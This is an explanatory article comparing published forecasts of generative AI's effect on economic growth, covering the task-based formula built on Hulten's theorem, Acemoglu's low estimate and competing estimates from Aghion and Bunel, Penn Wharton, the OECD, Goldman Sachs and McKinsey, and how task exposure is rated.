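# How large generative AI's economic effect will be, and what AI must be able to do to produce it

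## What the forecasts claim and how to read them

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from large amounts of text, images or computer code and produces new material of the same kind. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate the technology's effect on economic growth. Anton Shenk, a policy researcher at RAND, compared published forecasts in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) and found that their estimates of extra growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year. An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in size in 35 years. An extra 0.1 percentage points would shorten that to 33 years, and an extra 30 points to two and a half years.

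The two ends of that range measure somewhat different things. The low end is close to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate for American productivity. The high end comes from GATE, a computer model of the world economy by the research group Epoch AI. It is the model's total growth rate for world output, including growth that would have happened without AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of the model's builders, explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that they designed it for qualitative lessons. They think it extremely unlikely that its default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 will prove right.

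### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2020) leaves out unpaid work, such as the care parents give their own children, and subtracts imports. So when an American company buys foreign-made chips for a data centre, the purchase itself adds nothing to American GDP. Growth forecasts normally concern real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for inflation.

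The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines labour productivity as real output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with the combined input of labour and capital, such as machines, buildings and software. If a bakery buys a second oven and bakes more loaves per hour worked, its labour productivity rises. Its TFP stays the same if the extra bread is only what an extra oven normally yields. If the bakers find a better way to use the existing ovens and staff, both measures rise.

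The size of a forecast depends on whether it measures TFP, labour productivity or GDP. When TFP rises, new equipment becomes more profitable and firms buy more of it, so labour productivity rises by more than TFP. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply TFP growth by about 1.5 to get long-run labour productivity growth, according to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025). The same collection lists a forecast for the United States from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year of TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. GDP also depends on hours worked. If AI raised output per hour by 10 percent while total hours fell by 5 percent, GDP would rise by only 4.5 percent.

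### A higher level or faster growth

Some inventions raise an economy's productivity without permanently speeding up its growth. The Brookings Institution working paper *Generative AI at the crossroads* gives the light bulb as an example. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting it, and when nearly everyone had it, output per hour stayed higher but growth fell back to its old rate. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate.

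Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023), in *Machines of mind*, drew the difference as three paths. The baseline is productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year. On the "Level" path, generative AI adds 18 percent to productivity over ten years and nothing afterwards. On the "Level+Growth" path it also speeds up innovation, which adds one percentage point a year throughout. Compounding those assumptions from a starting level of 100 gives these figures:

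| Path | Growth a year, years 1–10 | Growth a year, years 11–20 | Level after 10 years | Level after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.5% | 1.5% | 116 | 135 |
| Level | 3.2% | 1.5% | 137 | 159 |
| Level+Growth | 4.2% | 2.5% | 151 | 193 |

On the "Level" path, the growth rate doubles for a decade and then returns to its earlier level. Someone who saw only those ten years could easily mistake the increase for a permanent one.

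Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, describe two kinds of invention with long-lived effects. General purpose technologies spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions, while "inventions in the method of invention" make research cheaper. They see suggestive evidence that generative AI is both. But cheaper research does not necessarily raise growth permanently. In the model of Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate. In the 2023 paper, which Korinek also co-wrote, more productive researchers and managers raise growth "in perpetuity". The two papers differ because they use different theories of innovation, not because they measure AI differently.

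To turn a total into a yearly rate, take the factor by which output multiplies, *M*, and the number of years, *T*:

yearly growth = *M*^(1/*T*) − 1

An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7 percent a year, while one that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6 percent a year. If both start at the same size, the second ends up five times as large as the first, though its growth rate is only three and a half times as high, because growth compounds. Smaller differences in growth rates also have large effects over time. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that output doubles in 28 years at 2.5 percent and in 20 years at 3.5 percent.

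### Putting forecasts into the same unit

In a well-known 2023 forecast, Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could add 7 percent to world GDP over ten years and 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Both figures appear in Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, but they imply effects of different sizes. Spread evenly, 7 percent over ten years is 1.07^(1/10) − 1, or just under 0.7 percent a year, while 1.5 points a year compounds to 16 percent over ten years. One reason for the mismatch is that the 1.5 points are for American labour productivity and the 7 percent is for world output. That cannot be the whole explanation, because BNN Bloomberg's *Goldman says AI will spur US productivity jump, global growth* gives the bank's figure for world productivity as 1.4 points a year, which compounds to 15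 percent, about twice the 7 percent. Anyone comparing Goldman Sachs' forecast with another therefore has to say which figure they are using.

The ten years also have no fixed start date, because the bank counted them from the point at which at least half of firms had adopted AI. A later forecast by the same two economists, Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, uses calendar years and puts the boost to American GDP growth at 0.4 percentage points by 2034. This looks like a sharp cut from the earlier 1.5 points, but at least some of the difference is probably because the forecasts have different starting points and the earlier one measures productivity growth rather than GDP growth.

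Other pairs of forecasts look further apart than they are. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise American GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and by 3.7 percent by 2075. This adds about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth over the first decade, with a peak of 0.2 in 2032, and very little later on. Karger and colleagues compare the long-run rate, under 0.04 points a year, with an OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year over ten years for the countries most exposed to AI. The bottom of the OECD range is ten times that long-run rate, but less than three times the Penn Wharton rate over the same ten years. The OECD figure is also for labour productivity, which normally comes out larger.

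Some forecasts give a total over ten years and others give a yearly rate, and the two are easy to confuse. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's 18 percent is a ten-year total. It means that after a decade the economy is 18 percent larger than it would have been without AI, which adds about 1.7 points to growth each year. Korinek and Suh also have an 18 percent figure, but theirs is a yearly growth rate, from a scenario in which AI takes over all work within 20 years. At that rate, the economy grows to more than five times its original size in a decade. Shenk's article in AI Frontiers mixes the two kinds of figure when it describes Acemoglu's 0.71 percent and Korinek and Suh's 18 percent as 25-fold apart. Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year total, so as yearly rates the two differ by a factor of about 250. The 18 percent also includes ordinary growth, which Acemoglu's figure leaves out.

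The OECD's most optimistic figure, an extra 1.3 percentage points of growth a year, is in the middle of the range of forecasts. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) applies it to an American economy of about $32 trillion. After one year the gain is $416 billion. After ten years output is 13 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, or nearly 14 percent with compounding. For comparison, labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by an average of 0.6 percent a year between 2014 and 2023.

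### Generative AI, reasoning models and agents

Most of these forecasts are about the effects of large language models. Such a model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, a computer adjusts the parameters using enormous quantities of text until the model is good at predicting the next word. Developers then fine-tune the model, for instance with examples of instructions and people's ratings of its answers. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference, and every request uses electricity and computing time.

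A reasoning model uses more computation at inference because its developers have trained it to work through intermediate steps before it answers. This helps most on problems that take several steps to solve. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, combined this method with several ways of saving computation. Baily and colleagues report that it performed as well as the leading models at a fraction of the cost.

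An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps. It can use tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and each step depends on the result of the last. Earlier coding assistants suggested lines for a programmer to accept or reject. With an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the programmer can hand over the whole job of finding a fault, changing the files and running the tests. Because an agent rereads the same material many times, the cost of inference (running the model) affects its adoption more than the cost of training.

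Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, where a task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract. Korinek and colleagues also distinguish a task from an instance, which is a single performance of it, because firms adopt AI instance by instance. A law firm may review some contracts with AI and others without it. Automation means that AI performs the task in the worker's place, while augmentation means that the worker still performs it and gets more done. A call centre can use the same software to suggest replies to its operators, which is augmentation, or to answer callers without them, which is automation.

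### From ability to output

Every forecast of this kind assumes, explicitly or not, that several conditions hold. AI has to be able to do a type of work well enough, and those tasks have to make up a noticeable share of the economy's production costs. Firms and workers also have to use AI for those tasks. Anton Korinek, who now leads economic research on transformative AI at Anthropic, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) that AI with amazing abilities has no economic impact if "nobody uses it". Each use has to save more than it costs to run the AI and check its work, and the freed workers and money have to go into producing something else that buyers want.

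The conditions multiply, so two careful forecasters who differ moderately on each one can reach very different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can help with tasks that account for half of all production costs, that firms use it for two-fifths of that work, and that each use cuts the cost by a quarter. The saving is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5 percent of costs, which is about half a percentage point a year if it arrives over a decade. A forecaster who doubles all three numbers gets 40 percent, eight times as much.

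Savings on existing costs are not enough to reach 30 points of growth a year. They raise the level of output, but they stop adding to growth once AI has spread to all the work it can do. Forecasts at the top of the range depend on a self-reinforcing process, such as AI that speeds up research or AI workers that firms can multiply much faster than a human population grows.

Forecasters disagree about both what AI will be able to do and how much those abilities will affect the economy. Some doubt that AI will have the necessary abilities. In Acemoglu's account, it will help little with tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success, such as finding the cause of a patient's cough. Korinek, on Shenk's reading, thinks tasks differ only in difficulty and that AI keeps mastering harder ones. Other forecasters accept that AI will have the abilities but doubt the economic effects,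 because regulation, liability and the work of reorganising a business slow adoption, or because the tasks AI doesn't do limit the gains from those it does. Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron, whose working paper ProMarket summarised in July 2026, criticise forecasters for focusing on what AI can do today and paying too little attention to how fast it spreads and how much of each job it will eventually reach.

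Researchers disagree about which of these doubts matters most. Cunningham compared the published forecasts and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this on a panel that included 69 economists. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, asked how likely each was, and asked for growth forecasts overall and under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for only 0.3 percent of the variance in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, while disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1 percent. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

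The percentages don't cleanly separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics. Each version combined research, coding and robotics, so two economists who both had "rapid" progress in mind may have imagined AI with different abilities, and their differences would be counted as disagreement about economics. The survey also included few people with the most extreme expectations of AI, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. Both findings could well be right about different groups. Economists who broadly agree on the technology disagree about how the economy will absorb it, while the gap between their forecasts and those of 20 or 30 percent growth may come much more from different views of what AI will be able to do.

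## How savings on single tasks become a GDP forecast

Many of the lower forecasts come from multiplying the share of work AI can help with, the share of that work firms do with AI, and the saving each time they use it. The justification is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978.

### Hulten's theorem and the task formula

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of a country's GDP and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper. The country can produce what it did before with 0.2 percent fewer resources. If the freed resources go into other work, output rises by about 0.2 percent. Wages, prices and people's jobs will change too, but under the theorem a forecaster can ignore these changes if the improvement is small.

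To derive it, write GDP as the sum, over all tasks *i*, of price times quantity:

*Y* = Σ *pᵢyᵢ*

Then hold labour and capital fixed and let AI raise the output of some tasks slightly. At existing prices GDP rises by Σ *pᵢ* d*yᵢ*. Dividing by *Y* gives the percentage increase:

d*Y*/*Y* = Σ (*pᵢyᵢ*/*Y*) × (d*yᵢ*/*yᵢ*)

Here *pᵢyᵢ*/*Y* is the task's share of GDP and d*yᵢ*/*yᵢ* is its productivity gain, which for small changes equals the percentage fall in its cost. Labour and capital have not changed, so the whole increase counts as total factor productivity (TFP).

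This leaves out the workers who move from one task to another. In a competitive economy the omission matters little, because an extra hour of work is worth about the same in every task. If an hour were worth more in sales than in bookkeeping, firms would already have moved workers into sales. The theorem therefore requires efficient markets. It also requires constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Korinek and colleagues note that under these conditions the theorem holds to a first approximation for any production technology.

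For AI, the sum reduces to four numbers:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks affected × adoption share × gain per task

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, about 60 percent in the United States. The share of tasks affected is weighted by pay, so a lawyer's hour counts for more than a cashier's. In the middle of their three scenarios for 2030, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects 30 percent of tasks, that firms use it for 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, and that the gain each time is 0.45. Multiplying these by the labour share gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. This figure is the same whether AI does the work alone or helps a worker do it, as long as the cost falls equally, but how much of the gain workers receive depends on which it does.

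Readers comparing such inputs need to check how each paper expresses the gain. The 0.45 is a logarithm, and the same gain can be stated as a 36 percent fall in cost or a 57 percent rise in output per unit of input.

The approximation becomes less accurate as the gains grow, because it weights every saving by the task's share of spending before AI arrived. If a task becomes much cheaper and buyers want only a little more of it, its share of spending shrinks and further savings on it matter less. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, although published estimates lie on both sides of one. At 0.5 the approximation overstates the gain, giving 0.032 for their middle scenario when their exact solution is 0.029. For their most extreme scenario, the MIT Stone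 Center's online comparison of forecasts, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, reports that the approximation gives 14.4 percent, while the published figure is 13.4 percent. These errors are small next to the disagreement about the inputs, and they become serious only when some tasks become almost free while others don't change.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known use of the formula, Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives one of the lowest results. It takes all four inputs for the United States from existing studies and data.

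Acemoglu began with a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 rate how much of each of about 19,000 work tasks AI could perform. He dropped every task that he read as scoring 50 percent or less and weighted the rest by wages. This left 20 percent of American work, measured by wages, exposed to AI, and he treated that share as 20 percent of GDP.

To estimate how much of this work AI could do profitably, Acemoglu used a figure from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They found that automation would be profitable for 23 percent of the tasks that computer vision could do. Acemoglu had no equivalent figure for language models, so he applied this one to all exposed tasks, which he admits is "not an innocuous step". Multiplying the exposed share, 20 percent, by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent of the economy's work.

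The saving per task comes from two experiments. In one, ChatGPT helped people finish short professional writing tasks 40 percent faster. In the other, customer service workers with an AI assistant resolved problems about 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent, and Acemoglu counts it as a saving on labour costs. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so he multiplies by the labour share in the industries where the exposed work takes place, 0.535:

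0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP is therefore 0.66 percent higher after ten years than it would have been without AI, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Many articles instead give 0.71 percent, which comes from the April 2024 draft. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes that draft's abstract. The labour share seems to explain the whole difference. Other economists took a labour share of 0.57 from the draft, and using it in place of 0.535 in the same multiplication gives 0.71. In the published article, the average labour share across all industries is 0.576, but the exposed work is in industries where it is slightly lower.

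Acemoglu also tried more generous inputs. In a third experiment, programmers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished an assignment 56 percent faster. He had left this experiment out because the assignment was narrow and suited the tool unusually well, but including it raises the result to 0.89 percent. If the cost of computer vision falls by 10 percent a year, automation is profitable for 30 percent of exposed tasks instead of 23 percent, and the result is again about 0.9 percent.

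The gain in GDP is larger because of the extra investment. GDP rises by 1.16 percent over the decade if the capital stock grows in line with output, and by at most 1.56 percent if there is an investment boom like those that followed earlier automation technologies. Acemoglu warns against reading the larger number as a larger benefit, since people consume less to fund the extra investment.

He then lowers the estimate because, he argues, the experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. In such tasks, like boiling an egg, success is easy to observe and depends in a simple way on what one does. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard to learn, because often nobody finds out for certain whether the diagnosis was right. For hard tasks, an AI model has to learn by imitating people. Since it's difficult to identify the best of them, the model will tend to perform like an average practitioner.

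To estimate how much exposed work is hard, Acemoglu and a research assistant sorted the verbs in task descriptions into easy ones, such as "compute", "transcribe" and "draft", and hard ones, such as "advise", "diagnose" and "hire". They labelled 500 tasks by hand and trained a statistical model to classify the rest of the 4,089 exposed tasks. The model estimated a 98 percent chance that maintaining equipment service records is easy, and a 10 percent chance for interviewing credit card applicants. Overall, 73 percent of the exposed work was classified as easy.

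No experiment had measured savings on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed 7 percent, half the figure for customer service. His estimate for easy and hard tasks combined is 0.53 percent over ten years. The 7 percent has little effect on this forecast, which would be 0.48 percent if AI saved nothing on hard tasks and the original 0.66 percent if it saved as much on them as on easy ones. The forecast is low mainly because Acemoglu expects AI to affect less than a twentieth of all work.

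### Which input matters most

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different inputs into Acemoglu's formula and got 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, which is ten times his result. The table uses the MIT Stone Center's comparison of the two papers. The last column shows what Acemoglu's 0.66 percent would become if only that row's input changed and the other three stayed as he set them.

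| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 0.7% |

Exposure affects the result most, and no experiment has measured it, because it rests on judgements about what AI could do. Aghion and Bunel took their 60 percent from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated the abilities that occupations require. Estimates based on rating individual tasks are near 20 percent. The two kinds of rating may measure different things, since an occupation can depend heavily on abilities that AI has, such as reading and writing, and still consist largely of tasks that AI can't carry out. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60 percent isn't a share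 of GDP, but they assume that the share of GDP would be similar.

Their case is better on the share worth automating. The 23 percent is the share that would be profitable to automate at the costs of the time. Svanberg and colleagues had themselves projected that it would reach about 50 percent within a decade if costs fell by 22 percent a year, roughly the recent trend in computing costs. Acemoglu answers that computing is only one part of the cost, and that the programming and data a firm also has to pay for don't get cheaper at the same rate. That is a good reason for using less than 50 percent, but a weaker one for assuming, as his main estimate does, that costs don't fall at all over ten years.

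The savings in both papers come from the same three experiments. Aghion and Bunel include the programming experiment, and for customer service they use the roughly 25 percent gain workers reached after a few months with the assistant instead of the 14 percent average. The economists therefore had similar evidence about AI's effect on a single task, and the tenfold gap comes mostly from how much of the economy they thought that evidence applied to.

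Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year, which is Acemoglu's forecast, if they use the lowest value they consider plausible for every input, and 1.24 if they use the highest.

They also made an estimate without using tasks, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. If AI raises productivity growth as much as information technology did in the United States from the mid-1990s, it will add 0.8 points a year. If it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 points. The economist Jonathan Haskel and his co-authors instead extrapolated recent investment in software, data and research. They expect AI to add up to 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker*, an announcement of a talk by Haskel. Both methods give results well above Acemoglu's. The comparison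 with electricity is weak evidence, though, because it assumes that AI is as important as electricity, which is what needs to be estimated.

### Penn Wharton and the OECD

The Penn Wharton Budget Model uses the same exposure ratings as Acemoglu but counts twice as much work as exposed. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) traces the difference to one category. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five bands by how much of each task AI could do: none, up to 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, and all of it. To make calculations easier, they gave the bands evenly spaced scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

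Acemoglu read the scores as percentages. A task in the middle band has a score of 0.5, so he took it to be 50 percent automatable and excluded it. Arnon used the band's definition, 50 to 90 percent, and counted those tasks at 70 percent. He also counted the next band up at 95 percent, where Acemoglu used 75. These choices raise exposure from 20 to 40 percent of the economy. Arnon's reading looks right because it follows the original definitions. This correction alone would double Acemoglu's estimate to about 1.3 percent over ten years, which is still small.

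Arnon keeps the 23 percent figure for tasks worth automating, so just under 10 percent of GDP is affected at first. That share grows to about 15 percent over two decades as automation becomes profitable for more tasks and the most exposed industries expand. Labour cost savings start at 25 percent, the average of seven studies, and rise to 40 percent over the coming decades. Multiplying 15 percent by 40 percent and by a labour share of 0.57 gives 3.4 percent, close to the published 3.7 percent gain by 2075.

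Arnon also accounts for timing. Acemoglu calculates only a total for the decade, while Arnon spreads the gain along an adoption curve modelled on personal computers, the internet and cloud computing. In past cases, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using the new technology ten years after it reached the mass market. The boost to annual TFP growth is 0.01 percentage points in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030, and it peaks in 2032. Because adoption is gradual, the gain by 2035 is only 1.5 percent, less than half of the eventual total. Korinek and colleagues list this Penn Wharton forecast among those comparable to Goldman Sachs' 1.5 percentage points a year. They seem to have mixed up the units, since Penn Wharton's 1.5 percent is for the whole decade.

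Acemoglu and Arnon apply an average saving to all affected work, although savings will vary a great deal between industries. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief follow Acemoglu's method to estimate a separate gain for each of 65 American industries. They then add up the gains using a model of the whole economy that accounts for industries buying from one another. They find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, with the largest gains in services that depend on knowledge and the smallest in industries that depend on manual work.

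Uneven productivity gains can hold back overall growth, which economists call the Baumol effect. When some industries become more productive, their prices fall, and a growing share of spending goes to the industries that have not improved. The economy's average growth then moves towards that of the slower industries. A formula with fixed spending shares can't capture this, which is one reason for the OECD's second step.

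### Goldman Sachs and McKinsey

Goldman Sachs' economists estimated that AI could eventually automate about 25 percent of labour tasks in advanced economies and 10 to 20 percent in emerging ones. Instead of using Hulten's theorem, they then asked what would happen to the workers' time. According to The National's summary of the report, *AI may affect 300 million jobs but will boost global economy* (2023), the growth comes from lower labour costs, new jobs and higher productivity among workers who keep theirs. This is the source of the estimated 1.5 percentage points a year for American productivity growth. Goldman Sachs estimated that world GDP could be as much as 15 percent higher in the long run if displaced workers find other jobs and there is enough capital to equip them.

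The task formula can be used to estimate the saving needed for that 15 percent gain. When capital grows in step with output, the labour share drops out of the formula, and the long-run gain in output is the share of tasks affected times the adoption share times the saving per task. With 25 percent of tasks affected and full adoption, a 15 percent gain needs a saving of 60 percent on each task. The saving would have to be larger for the world as a whole, since poorer countries have less work that AI can automate. But Joseph Briggs, co-author of the forecast, told a Goldman Sachs publication a year later that the average gain in studies of AI use was about 25 percent. To reach 60 percent, AI would have to go from assisting workers, as it did in those studies, to doing most of the work on the affected tasks. Acemoglu's calculation assumes that AI will mostly continue to assist workers.

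Goldman Sachs gives two reasons why its forecast for calendar years, 0.4 points for the United States in 2034, is so much lower. First, its ordinary forecasts already assume that new technology will keep raising productivity, and information technology has been the main source of productivity growth for 20 to 30 years, so adding all of AI's effect would count some of it twice. Second, productivity growth from other sources has been slowing. The bank therefore expects part of AI's contribution to replace growth from earlier technologies or offset this slowdown. Acemoglu's and Arnon's figures include no such deduction. They measure the gain against an economy without AI, so adding them to an ordinary growth forecast risks the same double counting.

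The consulting firm McKinsey's forecast is higher still. Acemoglu cites it as a rise of up to 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points in the annual GDP growth of advanced economies over the coming decade, which compounds to between 16 and 40 percent. McKinsey added generative AI to its earlier estimates for the automation of work, so the range includes the effects of other automation technologies. Comparing it with a forecast for generative AI alone therefore exaggerates the disagreement. For the world economy, McKinsey estimated a total of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion. Goldman Sachs equates 7 percent of world GDP with almost $7 trillion, which would make McKinsey's total about 17 to 26 percent of world output.

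### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Unit and horizon | Work affected | Gain on that work | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP, 10 years | 4.6% of tasks | 27% of labour cost | 0.07 |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | US TFP and GDP, to 2035 | just under 10% of GDP, later 15% | 25% of labour cost, later 40% | 0.15 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP, 10 years | 30% of tasks | 40% of labour cost | 0.68 |
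| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | US TFP, 10 years | differs by industry | differs by industry | up to 0.9 |
| Goldman Sachs, net forecast | US GDP, in 2034 | up to 25% of labour tasks | – | 0.4 |
| Goldman Sachs, potential | US labour productivity, 10 years of wide adoption | 25% of labour tasks | about 60% (implied by the long-run gain) | 1.5 |
| McKinsey | GDP of advanced economies, 10 years, all automation | – | – | 1.5 to 3.4 |

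Few of these forecasters have changed their growth figures much, although AI has changed a great deal since they made them. Acemoglu lowered his slightly between draft and publication, for a reason unrelated to AI's abilities. Aghion and Bunel repeat their 2024 estimates in a later newspaper article, *Ignore the doomsayers*. The OECD economists have raised theirs. An early version of their paper gave 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year, and a newer version gives 0.3 to 0.9, according to the abstract quoted in *奇跡か伝説か?* (himaginary, 2025), a Japanese economics blog.

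Goldman Sachs first put AI into its official growth forecasts in October 2023, with a boost of 0.1 percentage points in 2027, rising to 0.4 in 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023). The following year, Briggs said slow adoption was no reason to change the forecast, because it had assumed no effect before 2027. In June 2026 the bank raised its estimate of the share of American jobs that generative AI could displace to more than 9 percent, as PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reported. More displacement does not automatically mean more growth, and Briggs expects many of those layoffs not to happen until a recession, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in October in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

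### Objections and replies

The inputs come from older AI systems. GPT-4 produced the exposure ratings, and the experiments that measured the savings used ChatGPT-3.5 and an early version of Copilot. Today's agents can do work that those systems could not. But Eloundou and colleagues tried to look ahead, and the version of their ratings that Acemoglu used covers tasks that a language model could do with additional software that did not exist yet. Acemoglu set aside a broader version as too speculative for a ten-year forecast.

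If every task in the economy were exposed and the other inputs stayed the same, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of only 3.3 percent over ten years. If firms also used AI for all of that work, the gain would be 14 percent, or about 1.4 percentage points a year. One-time savings of 27 percent cannot produce growth of 10 or 20 percent a year, however widely AI spreads.

There is a good argument, though, that savings keep growing. Jones and Tonetti, who studied the history of automation, point out that a firm switches a task from workers to machines when the two cost about the same, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The savings come later, because machines improve faster than people do. They estimate that the gap in yearly improvement has been at least 3 percentage points across sectors. A one-time saving of 27 percent leaves out this later growth. Arnon lets savings rise to 40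 percent, but over decades, which looks slow if AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

A different approach is to measure what people use AI for now. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with Anthropic's, which is based on records of how people use its model Claude. Anthropic's estimate is 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, at least ten times Acemoglu's, even though both use the same task framework. Usage data avoid the problem of outdated ratings, but they may have the opposite bias and overstate the savings, because people tend to give Claude the work it is good at, where savings may be larger than on other work.

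Critics also object that the formula counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* lists four ways AI can raise productivity: automating tasks, helping workers with them, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks and products. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* starts its critique from this list. Acemoglu estimates only the first two effects, though he accepts that new tasks could in principle matter more than either. Much of the benefit of electricity came from new products, which a forecaster in 1900 would have missed by counting only savings on candles and steam engines. Arnon also leaves out new products, as well as changes in quality and effects on innovation.

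Acemoglu's reply about the new tasks, in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, is "I don't think we know those yet." He adds that some new products will be harmful even though they count towards GDP. In one study, students who used TikTok and Instagram valued a month's access at $53 on average, but would have paid $19 to get everyone they knew, themselves included, off the platforms. He calculates that if AI added 2 percent to GDP through products like these, people would be worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent. This is a fair point about welfare, but it doesn't support his GDP forecast, because harmful products would raise GDP like any others.

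He leaves out scientific discovery because he thinks large effects will take more than ten years. Even some economists with much higher forecasts would agree that the effect is small over a short period. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, faster research raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. They say this estimate is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other.

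The formula could also overstate the gains if AI mostly saves time on work of little value. Goldman Sachs itself expects the gains to come from "less difficult but time-consuming tasks". An hour that a lawyer saves on formatting documents may not be worth the lawyer's hourly wage. But under Hulten's theorem, if the lawyer can spend that hour on another client, it is worth a full hour of legal work, whatever task it came from. This reasoning works for small savings. If AI frees half of every lawyer's week, there may not be enough clients to fill the time, and the value of each additional hour falls.

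In Arnon's data, exposure to AI rises with earnings until somewhere between the 80th and 90th percentiles, where AI could do about half of the work, and falls among the very highest earners. Office and administrative jobs are the most exposed group at 76 percent, followed by business and finance at 68 percent, while construction is at 9 percent. Weighting by wages accounts for these differences between occupations. It can't show whether the parts of a job that AI takes over are worth as much as the parts it leaves, because wage data give one figure for the whole job.

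## Which abilities broad substitution would require

Acemoglu's forecast differs from Aghion and Bunel's more because of exposure than because of any other input. Economists estimate exposure from ratings of task descriptions or from records of what people use AI for. Neither source shows whether AI could achieve broad substitution, which means replacing workers across many tasks and occupations at lower cost and acceptable quality. The largest forecasts assume that it will.

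### Exposure ratings

Most ratings start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of about 1,000 occupations. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counted a task as exposed if a large language model could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needs to do it, without the recipient noticing a difference in quality. The five bands that Acemoglu and Arnon used come from a separate rating of how much of each task AI could do.

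Raters had to imagine a model that works only with text, reads at most 2,000 words and knows nothing about the past year. A task was directly exposed if this model alone was enough, as in translating a letter. It was indirectly exposed if the model would also need to handle images or use extra software, such as a tool that searches a company's files. The software didn't have to exist, as long as raters found it "easy to imagine".

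The ratings came from the researchers, from annotators who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, and from an early version of GPT-4. The annotators knew language models well but often did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. People and GPT-4 chose the same category about two-thirds of the time. People rated 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed and 47 percent as exposed directly or indirectly, while GPT-4 rated 14 and 56 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects 20, 30 or 50 percent of tasks in 2030, figures they took from the low end, the middle and near the top of this range.

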